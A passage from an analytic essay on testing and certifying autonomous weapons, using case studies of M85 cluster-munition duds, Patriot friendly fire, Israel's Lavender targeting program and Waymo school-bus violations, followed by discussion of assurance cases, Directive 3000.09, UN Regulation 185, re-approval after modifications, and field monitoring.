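| Stony ground east of Aytarun | at most 196 | 19 | at least 9.6 per cent |
| Olive groves south-east of Aytarun | 147 | 17 | 11.5 per cent |
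| Valley at Bafliyah | 49 | 6 | 12.2 per cent |

These figures leave out shells that malfunctioned. Three other shells at Bafliyah opened too low or hit the ground unopened, and with them included, a quarter of the bomblets there were duds. Nobody kept systematic records in Iraq, but a Norwegian officer who helped survey the area remembered two to four duds per shell, or 4 to 8 per cent.

The difference was partly due to the test range, which was flat and covered with hard gravel, ideal for a fuze that works on impact. The trial used more than 9,000 bomblets but tested the self-destruct mechanism only 35 times. The mechanism destroyed 26 bomblets and failed in nine, a failure rate of about a quarter. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 43 per cent. The remaining 95 duds had never armed, and the self-destruct mechanism cannot work in an unarmed bomblet. It also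 uses the same detonator as the impact fuze. The main fuze and its back-up could therefore fail together, like the two mechanisms in the scattered mines discussed earlier.

Gravel can't be the whole explanation, because the ground in Lebanon was mostly hard too. The weather was also good, and the Israeli gunners were not under enemy artillery fire. King and colleagues found duds whose fuzes had been crushed as they left the shell, and others with torn ribbons or parts bent by too much spin. Spin depends on how much propellant the gunners use. In the Norwegian tests, the failure rate was 0.92 per cent with a smaller charge and 1.47 per cent with a larger one, and Israeli guns with longer barrels can fire an even larger charge. The published average of 1.11 per cent does not show this difference. The Israeli bomblets were also six or seven years older than the Norwegian ones, but the researchers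 doubt that age mattered much.

The researchers acknowledge that their choice of sites was biased. They learned of each site from a report of unexploded bomblets, so they would have missed any place where every M85 had exploded. If bomblets failed independently at a true rate of 1 per cent, 61 per cent of shells would leave no duds, and only about one in 100,000 would leave six or more. Selection alone therefore explains these results poorly, unless a few shells were much worse than the rest. Israel did not release the number of shells it fired, so nobody outside its military can calculate the overall failure rate. It may have been well below 10 per cent, but it is hard to believe that it was below 1 per cent.

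The low test figure may also have changed how soldiers used the weapon. King and colleagues cite Human Rights Watch's finding that the promise of few duds "lulled" British forces in Iraq into taking less care. A certificate for an autonomous weapon could have the same effect, particularly if commanders forget the conditions that its percentage depends on.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in 2008, bases its exemptions on design features, such as having fewer than ten submunitions that each detect and attack a single target, and sets no permitted failure rate. An inspector can check those features without firing anything. Lithuania's withdrawal from the convention has revived the argument over failure rates. In its notice re-releasing the study, Norwegian People's Aid rejects the claim that any manufacturer can achieve a 1 per cent failure rate in combat. It adds that even at that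 rate, the cluster munitions fired into Lebanon in 2006 would have left about 40,000 duds.

### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that detects aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and launches interceptors. It does not use a trained network. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its main task was to stop short-range ballistic missiles. Its crews also had permission to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

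The military went to war without fixing one serious weakness that tests had already revealed. To tell friends from enemies, Patriot sends a coded radio signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft should reply. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted that the encrypted version of this system had performed poorly in many training exercises. The panel was puzzled that the problem had never received enough support to be properly fixed.

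Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the board counted eight certain successes and one probable one. But Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an Iraqi one and fired on it.

Patriot's error rate depends heavily on whether it is measured per engagement or per friendly sortie. Patriot engaged nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of its engagements were against its own side. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory used this figure and called it unacceptable. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. Both figures are correct. They differ so much because nearly everything in view was friendly, as in the earlier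 example of a road with very few military vehicles.

Testers would have needed about 61,000 friendly flights without a mistake to rule out an error rate of one in 20,500 at 95 per cent confidence, more than were flown in the whole war. The 18 per cent figure is also imprecise, because two errors in eleven engagements are compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent.

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), it had just begun its descent when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile flying straight at the battery. The battery signalled the aircraft and got no reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have changed its classification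 as the aircraft's path changed.

A British board of inquiry identified eight contributory factors. The computer's criteria were based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, so they were far broader than the threat from Iraq required. The Tornado's transponder was faulty, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. A simpler, unencrypted identification code might have helped, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew had only a radio link through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

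Several safeguards failed in the same minute, some of them from a common cause. The board thought the missing communications link might also have made it harder for the battery to receive the simpler codes.

The crew had followed their rules of engagement. US Central Command's investigation, described in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), reached the same conclusion and found no negligence. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's transponder, while the British board also criticized the rules, the training and the computer's criteria. The choice of explanation matters to a tester because a better transponder would have saved this aircraft, but the criteria would still have been too broad for the next aircraft with a faulty one.

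The training did not match the war either. According to an army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but the crews faced nine missiles in 30 days, among thousands of friendly flights.

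The board sensibly recommended giving operators more control, but the crew that shot down the Tornado already had the final decision. They lacked time, information and any training in recognizing false alarms. A rule requiring a person to approve each shot would not have given them these.

Shooting down a friendly warplane by mistake does not breach the rule of distinction, which protects civilians and civilian objects. Patriot is still relevant to that rule because a crew would have to recognize a civilian aircraft with much the same equipment, and perhaps just as quickly.

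### Lavender

Lavender is an Israeli program that scored nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, according to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024). The article is based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Lavender recommended targets to people, who approved the strikes, so it was not an autonomous weapon. It is relevant because an army reportedly used a statistical test to decide how far to rely on a trained system.

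About two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, intelligence staff reportedly checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They judged 90 per cent of the selections correct. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

The exact sample size is not public. Suppose that it was 400 and that Lavender was right about 360. The standard error is

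√(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) = 0.015

and 1.96 standard errors either side of 90 per cent gives a 95 per cent interval of about 87 to 93 per cent. For an estimate of average accuracy, that is fairly precise. A sample of 4,000 would have narrowed the interval to about 89 to 91 per cent, which would hardly have changed anyone's decision. The serious problems lie in what the staff measured and how the army used the result.

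One of the officers told +972 Magazine that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak. If it was wrong about 10 per cent of them, that would be 3,700 people, or roughly 2,600 to 4,800 using the interval from the sample. But the sample's error rate may not hold for the longer list, because the same officer recalled that the army lowered the score at which someone became a target when targets ran short. As an invented example, suppose that 20,000 people were above the original threshold, with 90 per cent accuracy, and that a lower threshold added 17,000 more, with 60 per cent accuracy. Accuracy over the whole list would fall to 76 per cent, with 8,800 people wrongly marked. Lowering the threshold normally reduces accuracy, and a test at the old threshold cannot measure by how much.

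The 90 per cent figure also depends on who counts as a member. A source who had worked with the program's developers said the training data included civil defence workers labelled as Hamas operatives. Civil defence workers are normally civilians under the law of armed conflict. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have marked some unlawful targets as correct, and the legal error rate would have been higher than 10 per cent. Checking a larger sample with the same definition would not have corrected this.

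The officers also said that Lavender tended to misidentify police, civil defence workers, relatives of fighters, men with the same name as a fighter, and people using a phone that a fighter had once owned. As with the machine that attacked every ambulance, the average error rate hides a pattern that the army could have acted on. But the only check the officers described for low-ranking targets was confirming that the person was a man, which took one of them about 20 seconds. That check could catch a woman selected by mistake, but not a man from any of these groups.

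Human Rights Watch argues in its June 2026 briefing that an army cannot rely on time pressure it created by choosing a faster method. Someone might still defend such a short check by citing the number of targets and the pressure of war, but the argument seems right for planned attacks on people at home, since waiting another hour to check a name would rarely have put soldiers in immediate danger.

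### Why the sample cannot settle proportionality

Even if Lavender had been right about all 400 people, the sample would not have shown that any strike was proportionate. The staff checked whether each person belonged to an armed group, not who else was in the building, what bomb the air force would use or how much military advantage the person's death would bring.

A strike on a correctly identified low-ranking fighter might hit him alone on a road, or asleep in a block of flats with his family and neighbours. The identification would count as correct in both cases, but the expected civilian harm would be very different. According to the magazine's sources, the army usually attacked such men at home because they were easier to find there. Two of the sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter. Whether or not that is accurate,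 measuring how often a system identifies fighters correctly can't establish whether such a limit is lawful.

### The Israeli military's denial and later evidence

The Israeli military rejects much of this account. In a statement to the *Guardian*, the IDF said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that it was a list of people approved for attack. According to the statement, analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful, and commanders assess the expected civilian harm and military advantage for each target separately. The military also denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

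Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that in both accounts, software compiles intelligence about people before an analyst looks at it. The accounts differ on what the analyst does next. Officers could have been told to verify every target and still have spent only 20 seconds on each one, either because they did not follow the instruction or because their superiors accepted a very brief check as verification.

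The claim that no system predicts membership is harder to reconcile with the other evidence. The magazine obtained a recording of a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli intelligence officer described a tool that finds dangerous people by their similarity to known militants. He said that his unit ranked the results and set a threshold, and that people made the final decisions. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of a December 2024 *Washington Post* report, three people familiar with the systems said that Lavender dated from 2020 and scored each person's likelihood of membership. The military told the *Washington Post*, as quoted by Ynetnews, that its tools had "minimized collateral damage" and made a human-led process more accurate.

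There is good evidence that a scoring system existed, but the evidence for the 90 per cent figure and the 20-second checks is weaker because it comes mainly from officers whom outsiders cannot question. The military could support its claim about accuracy by publishing the sample, the definitions and the results of later strikes, even if it removed the names.

In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that finds Lavender in violation of humanitarian law. Ben Daniel argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. His argument points to a danger for certification in general, because a measured accuracy can make each strike look individually assessed even if people assessed only the program.

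### Waymo's cars

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Road traffic is much easier to study than war. Waymo knows how far its cars have driven, American regulators require it to report crashes, and police and insurance records allow a comparison with human drivers. Traffic rules are also fairly concrete, so an observer can usually tell from a video whether a car stopped when it had to.

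Before removing the human driver from its cars, Waymo tested them in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads with a person ready to take over. Since then, according to the company's own analysis, its cars have had far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, although the result depends on which drivers count as comparable.

The cars have nevertheless repeatedly broken the law on passing school buses. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop sign extended, because children may be crossing. In October 2025 the federal road-safety regulator opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. Waymo changed its software in November, but the district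 counted further violations after the change. In December the company filed a formal recall covering about 3,000 cars, which for a software fault means a software update. More violations followed in Austin in early 2026.

A low rate of injury crashes is compatible with all of this, because a car that passes a stopped bus without hitting a child does not add to the crash figures. Stopped school buses are also rare in ordinary driving, so millions of miles can provide much evidence about rear-end collisions and very little about buses. The testers would have needed a separate result for buses, just as the earlier machine needed one for ambulances.

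The Austin police who deal with these violations compared Waymo's cars with human drivers, noting that about 98 per cent of people who get one ticket for passing a school bus do not get a second. Each of those drivers learns separately, but Waymo's cars share the same software, so an update either corrects the fault in every car at once or leaves it in the whole fleet.

A regulator faced with such a pattern could narrow the cars' operating conditions, for example by keeping them off school routes while the buses are running. This is a middle course between excusing the pattern because the average is good and banning the cars everywhere. To take it, the regulator would need to know what the cars had done and where.

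In Austin, the evidence of violations came from cameras on the school buses, which belonged to neither Waymo nor the regulator. The violations would not have appeared in Waymo's crash statistics.

The comparison with weapons has limits. Most other drivers are not trying to deceive a Waymo car, and the car can often slow down and get help from a remote employee in unclear situations. Breaking a traffic rule is also far less serious than attacking a civilian. But if a company with many millions of recorded miles can miss a fault involving something as visible as a school bus with flashing lights, an army with a few thousand staged encounters should expect to miss some faults too.

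### The limits of field data

Field reports come mostly from cases that went wrong. Investigators examined in great detail how Patriot shot down two aircraft. There is no equally detailed public account of the times the computer misclassified a friendly aircraft and the crew held fire, although those cases would show how often the fault occurred. Weapons that caused no scandal hardly appear in the public record. Estimating the reliability of military systems from famous failures would therefore make them look worse than they are.

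Governments and companies have an incentive to publish successes and withhold failures. Nobody knows what proportion of wrongful strikes outsiders learn about, and it probably differs between wars. If it is one in five, ten known cases mean fifty actual ones. Journalists can reach only some places, and a mistaken strike on a remote farm may leave no witness.

Secrecy makes it difficult to correct for either bias. The full report on Patriot is classified, and even with access to classified evidence, the Defense Science Board often had too little data to establish the exact causes. Human Rights Watch says American forces reportedly used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform with Anthropic's Claude built in, to identify priority targets in the war that the United States began against Iran in February 2026. Officials credited AI with much of the campaign's speed, while some critics blamed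 over-reliance on it for targeting errors and civilian deaths. The Pentagon's figures showed a surge in use, but they cannot settle that dispute because they do not show how many of the recommendations were wrong.

Missing denominators are just as serious. Outsiders often know the number of wrongful strikes but not the total number of strikes, so they can't calculate an error rate. Even Waymo's record has this gap, because the 19 violations in Austin can't be turned into a violation rate without knowing how many stopped buses the cars met. The rate would be very poor if they met 200, but might be better than many human drivers manage if they met 20,000.

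For the same reasons, the absence of reported violations is weak evidence of compliance. If an army has used a weapon 50 times without any known violation, the formula for clean trials excludes only violation rates above about 6 per cent, assuming observers would have noticed every violation. If they would have noticed only half, that limit rises to about 12 per cent.

Some kinds of failure are much easier to find than others. A dud bomblet stays in the ground, where a clearance team can photograph it a year later. An investigator trying to find out whether a man killed in his home was a fighter may need his phone records, his neighbours' testimony and the intelligence that led to the strike, and opposing sides may hold different parts of this evidence. The investigator also needs to know what the attacker could reasonably have believed beforehand, because that is the legal basis for judging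 the attack.

An army could collect much better data if its weapons recorded every encounter, including those in which they did not fire, along with the software version, the sensor images and the threshold in use. Analysts could then calculate separate rates for each kind of target and notice when an update made one of them worse. But these records would contain only what the weapon's sensors detected. If the network mistook an ambulance for a troop carrier, the log would list a successful strike on a military vehicle until someone inspected the wreck.

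## How the kinds of evidence can be combined

A proof can show that the vehicle-hunting machine will stay inside its area, but not what it will attack there. Trials can measure how often it fires on ambulances, but they can't show whether an attack is proportionate. Engineers combine such evidence in a structured argument called an assurance case, or a safety case when its main claim is about safety. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's note on new rules for driverless cars, describes a safety case as an evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. Safety cases spread in Britain after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. Operators then had to explain in writing why each platform was safe, instead of only following a list of rules.

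### A case for the vehicle-hunting machine

The top claim is that trained commanders can use the machine lawfully within stated operating conditions. Suppose these conditions allow attacks only on tanks, in one mapped area, for at most two hours, by day and in dry weather, with no civilian traffic. The engineers split the top claim into narrower ones until a proof, a trial or a named person can support each one.

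| Evidence | What it establishes | What it assumes | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about the filter | The machine never fires at a point outside its area or after its deadline | Position errors stay within the stated margin, and the clock works | The engineers who wrote the model and the specification |
| Trials | An upper bound on wrongful attacks for each type of vehicle in each condition | The trials are independent, and the test vehicles resemble those in the area | The test authority |
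| Legal review | Which rules apply, which targets need their own limits and how much risk is acceptable | The file is complete, and the army will use the machine as described | The reviewers and the official who approves the machine |
| Exercises | Trained commanders notice when a condition no longer holds | They behave in war as they did in the exercise | The training command |
| The commander's judgment | The expected civilian harm of this attack is not excessive | Intelligence about the area is accurate and recent | The commander |

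The trials have to include civilian vehicles even though the conditions exclude them, because surveillance can miss a bus or a bus can arrive in the second hour.

The commander makes the judgment after the authority signs the certificate, so the authority can certify only that a commander will be able to make it, with recent surveillance, the machine's error rates and the power to refuse. Exercises can test this. If commanders in an exercise activate the machine while a bus is crossing the area, the top claim is in doubt even if the machine holds fire.

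Commanders can also be wrong when all their information agrees. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan, where he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was close, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. The snipers and the machine-gun team may well have been watching the same movement, in which case the second report added little. Ramos still wants people to make lethal decisions in close ground combat, though he thinks an AI system that flagged contradictions might have helped him.

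Several good pieces of evidence can combine into a fairly weak case. Suppose the top claim depends on four supporting claims, each with a 5 per cent chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20 per cent. With twenty such claims, this upper limit reaches 100 per cent, so the calculation gives no assurance. A case is therefore easier to trust when it is short and covers a narrow use.

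### When the parts disagree

The test of 3,129 encounters described earlier allows up to 22 violations. If the test includes 22 ambulances, and the machine attacks all of them and makes no other mistakes, it passes. A legal reviewer should still reject the result, because the errors fall on one protected class and a commander can foresee them. An assurance case can prevent this conflict by making "the machine does not attack ambulances" a separate claim that the top claim depends on.

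The army could respond by excluding every road that ambulances might use, but the commander would then have to know where the ambulances are instead of relying on the network to avoid them. The army could also have the developers retrain the network. But even if the new network spares every ambulance, the results for tanks and buses came from the old network, and the new one may perform worse on them.

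A filter can also make the trial results less reliable. Krasowski and Althoff suspected that their filter took a trained ship into unfamiliar situations. The machine's filter might similarly send it along the edge of its area, where it sees vehicles from angles that were rare in the trials. The testers should therefore run the trials with the filter on.

The evidence can also conflict over how long the weapon may stay active. The proof works as well for a limit of twenty hours as for two, but the commander's knowledge of the traffic may be out of date after one hour. Shortening the activation period makes the commander's judgment more reliable without requiring a new proof or trial. When one part of a case is weak, narrowing the operating conditions is often the easiest way to strengthen it, though it also makes the weapon less useful.

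### Directive 3000.09

The United States has a procedure that combines most of these parts. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires three senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before fielding. The first review checks, among other things, that the design keeps attacks within the intended time and area, that test plans exist and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. The second requires trained operators, a monitoring regime, a full legal review and results from realistic tests that include enemy countermeasures.

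The vehicle-hunting machine would need both approvals. Its manufacturer could not avoid them by arguing that the commander had already selected "tanks", because a general class of targets is not a specific target group under the directive. A supervised system that defends a staffed base against incoming missiles needs no senior review, though it still needs testing and legal review. This exemption depends on what the system is meant to attack, which may differ from what it does attack. Patriot was also defending against missiles when its computer misclassified a Tornado jet as one.

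The directive does not set a maximum error rate. Tests have to provide "sufficient confidence", and developers have to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The directive adds that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking, which is sensible because a weapon that never fires is useless. Officials still have to decide what is acceptable, and the directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

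The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Outsiders also can't easily tell how the review works in practice. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through it.

The directive may soon change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update it within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents the memorandum as a way to speed up adoption while ensuring that fielded systems are robust, steerable and controllable. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona (2026) asked in a letter whether 90 days allowed enough analysis and how the new version would prevent friendly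 fire. He warned that weaker safeguards would also put civilians at risk, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement for the 2023 text. Congress may write part of the directive into law. A Senate committee put its phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into the committee's draft of the annual defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

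The Pentagon also has fewer people for testing. The directive relies heavily on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office sets standards for realistic tests and judges whether major weapons have met them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. The armed services run most of the tests, so the number of trials won't necessarily fall by half. But there will be fewer people outside the services to notice when a trial omits something important, such as ambulances.

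### The United Nations regulation on automated driving

UN Regulation No. 185, on the approval of vehicles with automated driving systems, sets out a procedure built explicitly around a safety case. The United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), but it is not yet in force. The parties have six months from 30 July to object, and the regulation can take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do (United Nations, 2026). The forum also produced a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under an agreement that leaves each country to put the rules into its own law.

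The rules require evidence about both the car and its manufacturer. The manufacturer needs a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding hazards, correcting them and recording what was done. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), it also has to test the car virtually, on tracks and on real roads, and explain in a safety case why the results are good enough. Auditors can then check whether the company follows its own procedures, which a test drive would not show. After approval, the manufacturer has to monitor its cars in service and report problems.

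According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The rules do include a benchmark, however. UN News (2026) reports that an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. This has the same weakness as comparing a weapon with a soldier, because a system can be better on average and still pass stopped school buses. The rules also require compliance with traffic law, so a regulator need not excuse violations because the system is better on average. In November the forum received draft guidance on evidence and the structure of safety cases, meant to help authorities in different countries apply the rules in the same way (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

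The two models assign responsibility differently. A carmaker presents its case to an approval authority that does not sell cars, and countries that apply No. 185 recognize one another's approvals. Under Directive 3000.09, the officials who approve a weapon belong to the department that wants it. A state bound by Article 36 that bought the weapon would still have to review it itself.

They also differ on what people have to do. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) compares the directive's 2012 version with American policy on driverless cars. It distinguishes direct control, such as an operator's power to override a machine, from indirect control, which rests on trust in the machine's performance. The transport department no longer assumed that a car needed a human driver, so its policy depended on indirect control. The directive uses both, because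 it requires extensive testing and also requires a weapon to stop or ask an operator if it can't complete an attack as intended.

For the vehicle-hunting machine, the car rules are the better model for independent approval and reporting. The directive is better on enemy countermeasures, which carmakers can mostly ignore. An army could combine them by having an authority outside the procurement chain examine the assurance case, using security-cleared staff if the evidence is secret. Neither model provides a way to approve proportionality judgments in advance, and the car rules don't need one because a car never has to judge whether reaching its destination justifies killing bystanders.

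### When a change voids an approval

An approval applies to one version of a system under one set of conditions. If every bug fix required a new review, engineers might leave bugs unfixed. But an army that never repeated a review could end up using a system that nobody had approved.

States have proposed several words for the threshold. The 2025 Geneva draft concerned systems that could "significantly" modify their own mission parameters. The draft under discussion in late summer 2026 required a review when a modification had a "substantial" impact. According to the United Nations transcripts, Belgium, Mexico and other states had concerns about that word. Britain and Mozambique preferred "material", which Britain said was more familiar to legal reviewers. Some delegations wanted to delete the whole provision, while Spain and Ukraine defended it as a safeguard. Directive 3000.09 requires a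 new senior review when a modified weapon "substantially" differs in its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures, and so falls outside the earlier approval.

Neither "material" nor "substantial" specifies a measurement, though "material" may sound like the lower threshold. The rest of Britain's proposal is more helpful because its test is whether the change affects how the system identifies, selects and engages targets, or its expected effects. Changing one number in the software, such as the confidence needed to fire, could affect all of these, while rewriting thousands of lines of code for the maintenance display might affect none.

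An assurance case makes the decision easier because it lists what each piece of evidence assumes. Engineers can check whether a change makes an assumption false:

| Change | Proof about the area | Trials | Legal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers retrain the network | Still valid, because the filter blocks the shot whatever the network does | Testers repeat them | Reviewers examine the new error rates |
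| The army fits a less accurate satellite receiver | Invalid until engineers widen the margin | Results for recognition still count | Still valid if the new proof succeeds |
| The enemy covers trucks with branches | Still valid | Results for trucks no longer apply | Reviewers reconsider the conditions |
| The army adds borrowed civilian trucks to the target list | Still valid | Testers need new trials | Reviewers start again, because the trucks are targets only while an army uses them |

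The enemy's branches can undermine the approval even though nobody has touched the machine. A rule that covers only modifications would miss this.

Small changes can also add up. If each of 50 updates increases the violation rate by 2 per cent of its current value, the final rate is about 2.7 times the original, even though no single update would look material or substantial. Testers should therefore compare each version with the one that the authority approved, not just with the previous one.

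Learning during use is the extreme case. If the machine's network changed after every mission, the twenty conditions described earlier would require 5,980 clean trials between missions. Vestner and Borgesano (2025), in *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, look to the practice for cyber weapons, which also evolve, for guidance on when to repeat a review. One solution is to let copies learn in a laboratory and send out a new version only after it passes the tests. Another is to allow learning only in functions where a proof holds whatever the machine learns, such as choosing a route inside a boundary that a filter enforces.

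Engineers may be able to keep part of a proof when a change affects only some situations. Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025), in *VeRecycle*, give the example of a robot in a warehouse with slippery floors. A certificate shows that, with probability at least 0.88, the robot will get from one room to another without hitting a wall. Then an obstacle appears in a third room that the robot does not need to enter. The method treats every visit to that room as a failure, so nobody has to work out how the robot would behave there.

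The certificate's values, like those in Kong and colleagues' method, are at most 1 at the start. If the lowest value in the changed region is *c*, the robot enters that region with probability at most 1/*c*. The surviving guarantee is

min(0.88, 1 − 1/*c*)

In the warehouse, the remaining guarantee is 0.70, which corresponds to a *c* of about 3.3. If *c* were below 1, no guarantee would remain. In the reported experiments, this took about a thousandth of the computation needed for a new certificate.

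The method would suit a flooded road whose location the army knows. It would not help with a retrained network, which may behave differently everywhere. The changed region would then include the starting point, where the value is at most 1, so the method would give no useful guarantee.

Whether a new review is needed also depends on what counts as a weapon system. CSIS argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as one in its own right. On that view, updating that software on a server hundreds of kilometres away could require a new review even if the drone that fires has not changed.

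### Monitoring and withdrawal

Directive 3000.09 requires monitoring for changes in a system's design or surroundings that call for more tests. It also requires a demonstration before fielding that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Quick reprogramming is useful only if testing is quick too, since a hurried correction can introduce a new fault.

Counting violations is a slow way to notice a change. Suppose the authority approved the machine at one wrongful attack in 5,000 encounters, and new camouflage raises the rate to one in 1,000. Analysts will suspend the machine if they find four or more wrongful attacks in 5,000 encounters. At the approved rate, this rule causes a false alarm about 2 per cent of the time. At the higher rate, it detects the change nearly three times in four, but by then the machine has wrongly attacked at least four vehicles.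 These figures hold only if analysts learn about every wrongful attack, which they rarely do in a war.

Breaches of the operating conditions give an earlier warning. If the machine's cameras record a civilian bus inside the area, the condition that there be no civilian traffic has been breached, even if the machine held fire. If this happens on ten missions out of fifty, the commanders' surveillance is not good enough, and the authority can act before anyone dies. Analysts still need independent pictures of the area for some missions, because the network's mistakes are carried into the log.

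At the Geneva talks, Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security proposed that states should keep records, such as operational logs, to review how their systems functioned. The car rules go further. Vehicles must record safety-relevant data, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes a draft under which manufacturers report critical and significant occurrences. A separate Pentagon directive requires units to report suspected violations of the law of war up the chain of command. Such reporting can miss a case in which the machine could have attacked a bus but did not, because nobody was harmed and no violation is suspected.

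One confirmed attack on an ambulance should normally be enough to suspend use of every machine with the same software wherever ambulances might appear. Commanders may object that losing a weapon in the middle of a battle puts their soldiers in danger. The approval can therefore include a fallback, such as requiring an operator to confirm each target until investigators find the cause. Directive 3000.09 contains no procedure for withdrawing an approval.

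A suspension also has to reach the machines. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that a responsible official could not deploy an AI agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke that authority. They propose registering AI systems under digital legal instruments that software checks whenever a system acts. An enemy could jam a message revoking a weapon's authority. It would be safer for the authority to expire after, say, a day, so that the weapon cannot start another mission until it receives a renewal. Jamming would then leave the weapon unable to attack, which could still benefit the enemy.

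### Weak evidence in a strong structure

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's report of the official inquiry, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people responsible for the safety case had generally assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

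The engineer Nancy Leveson has objected more generally that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports this conclusion and overlook evidence against it. People writing an assurance case for a weapon would have the same incentive, and secrecy would keep most critics from reading it. They could give a minister a computer-checked proof, thousands of clean trials and a favourable legal opinion. The minister might be more impressed by this collection than by any one of the documents, even if they all left out ambulances.

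Defenders of assurance cases can reply that the evidence would be just as weak without one. It would be spread across separate files, and engineers, testers and lawyers could each assume that someone else had considered ambulances. A good case has to state "we assume that no ambulance will enter the area" and name the person responsible for that assumption, which gives critics a specific claim to challenge. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that their writers would start from what could go wrong.

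The reply is convincing only if someone with access to the evidence is trying to find fault with the case and can stop the approval. That person should see the failed trials and the earlier versions of the network, as well as the results the developers chose to include. The authority could also test its reviewers by giving them an assurance case with the ambulance trials removed and seeing whether they ask for the missing trials.
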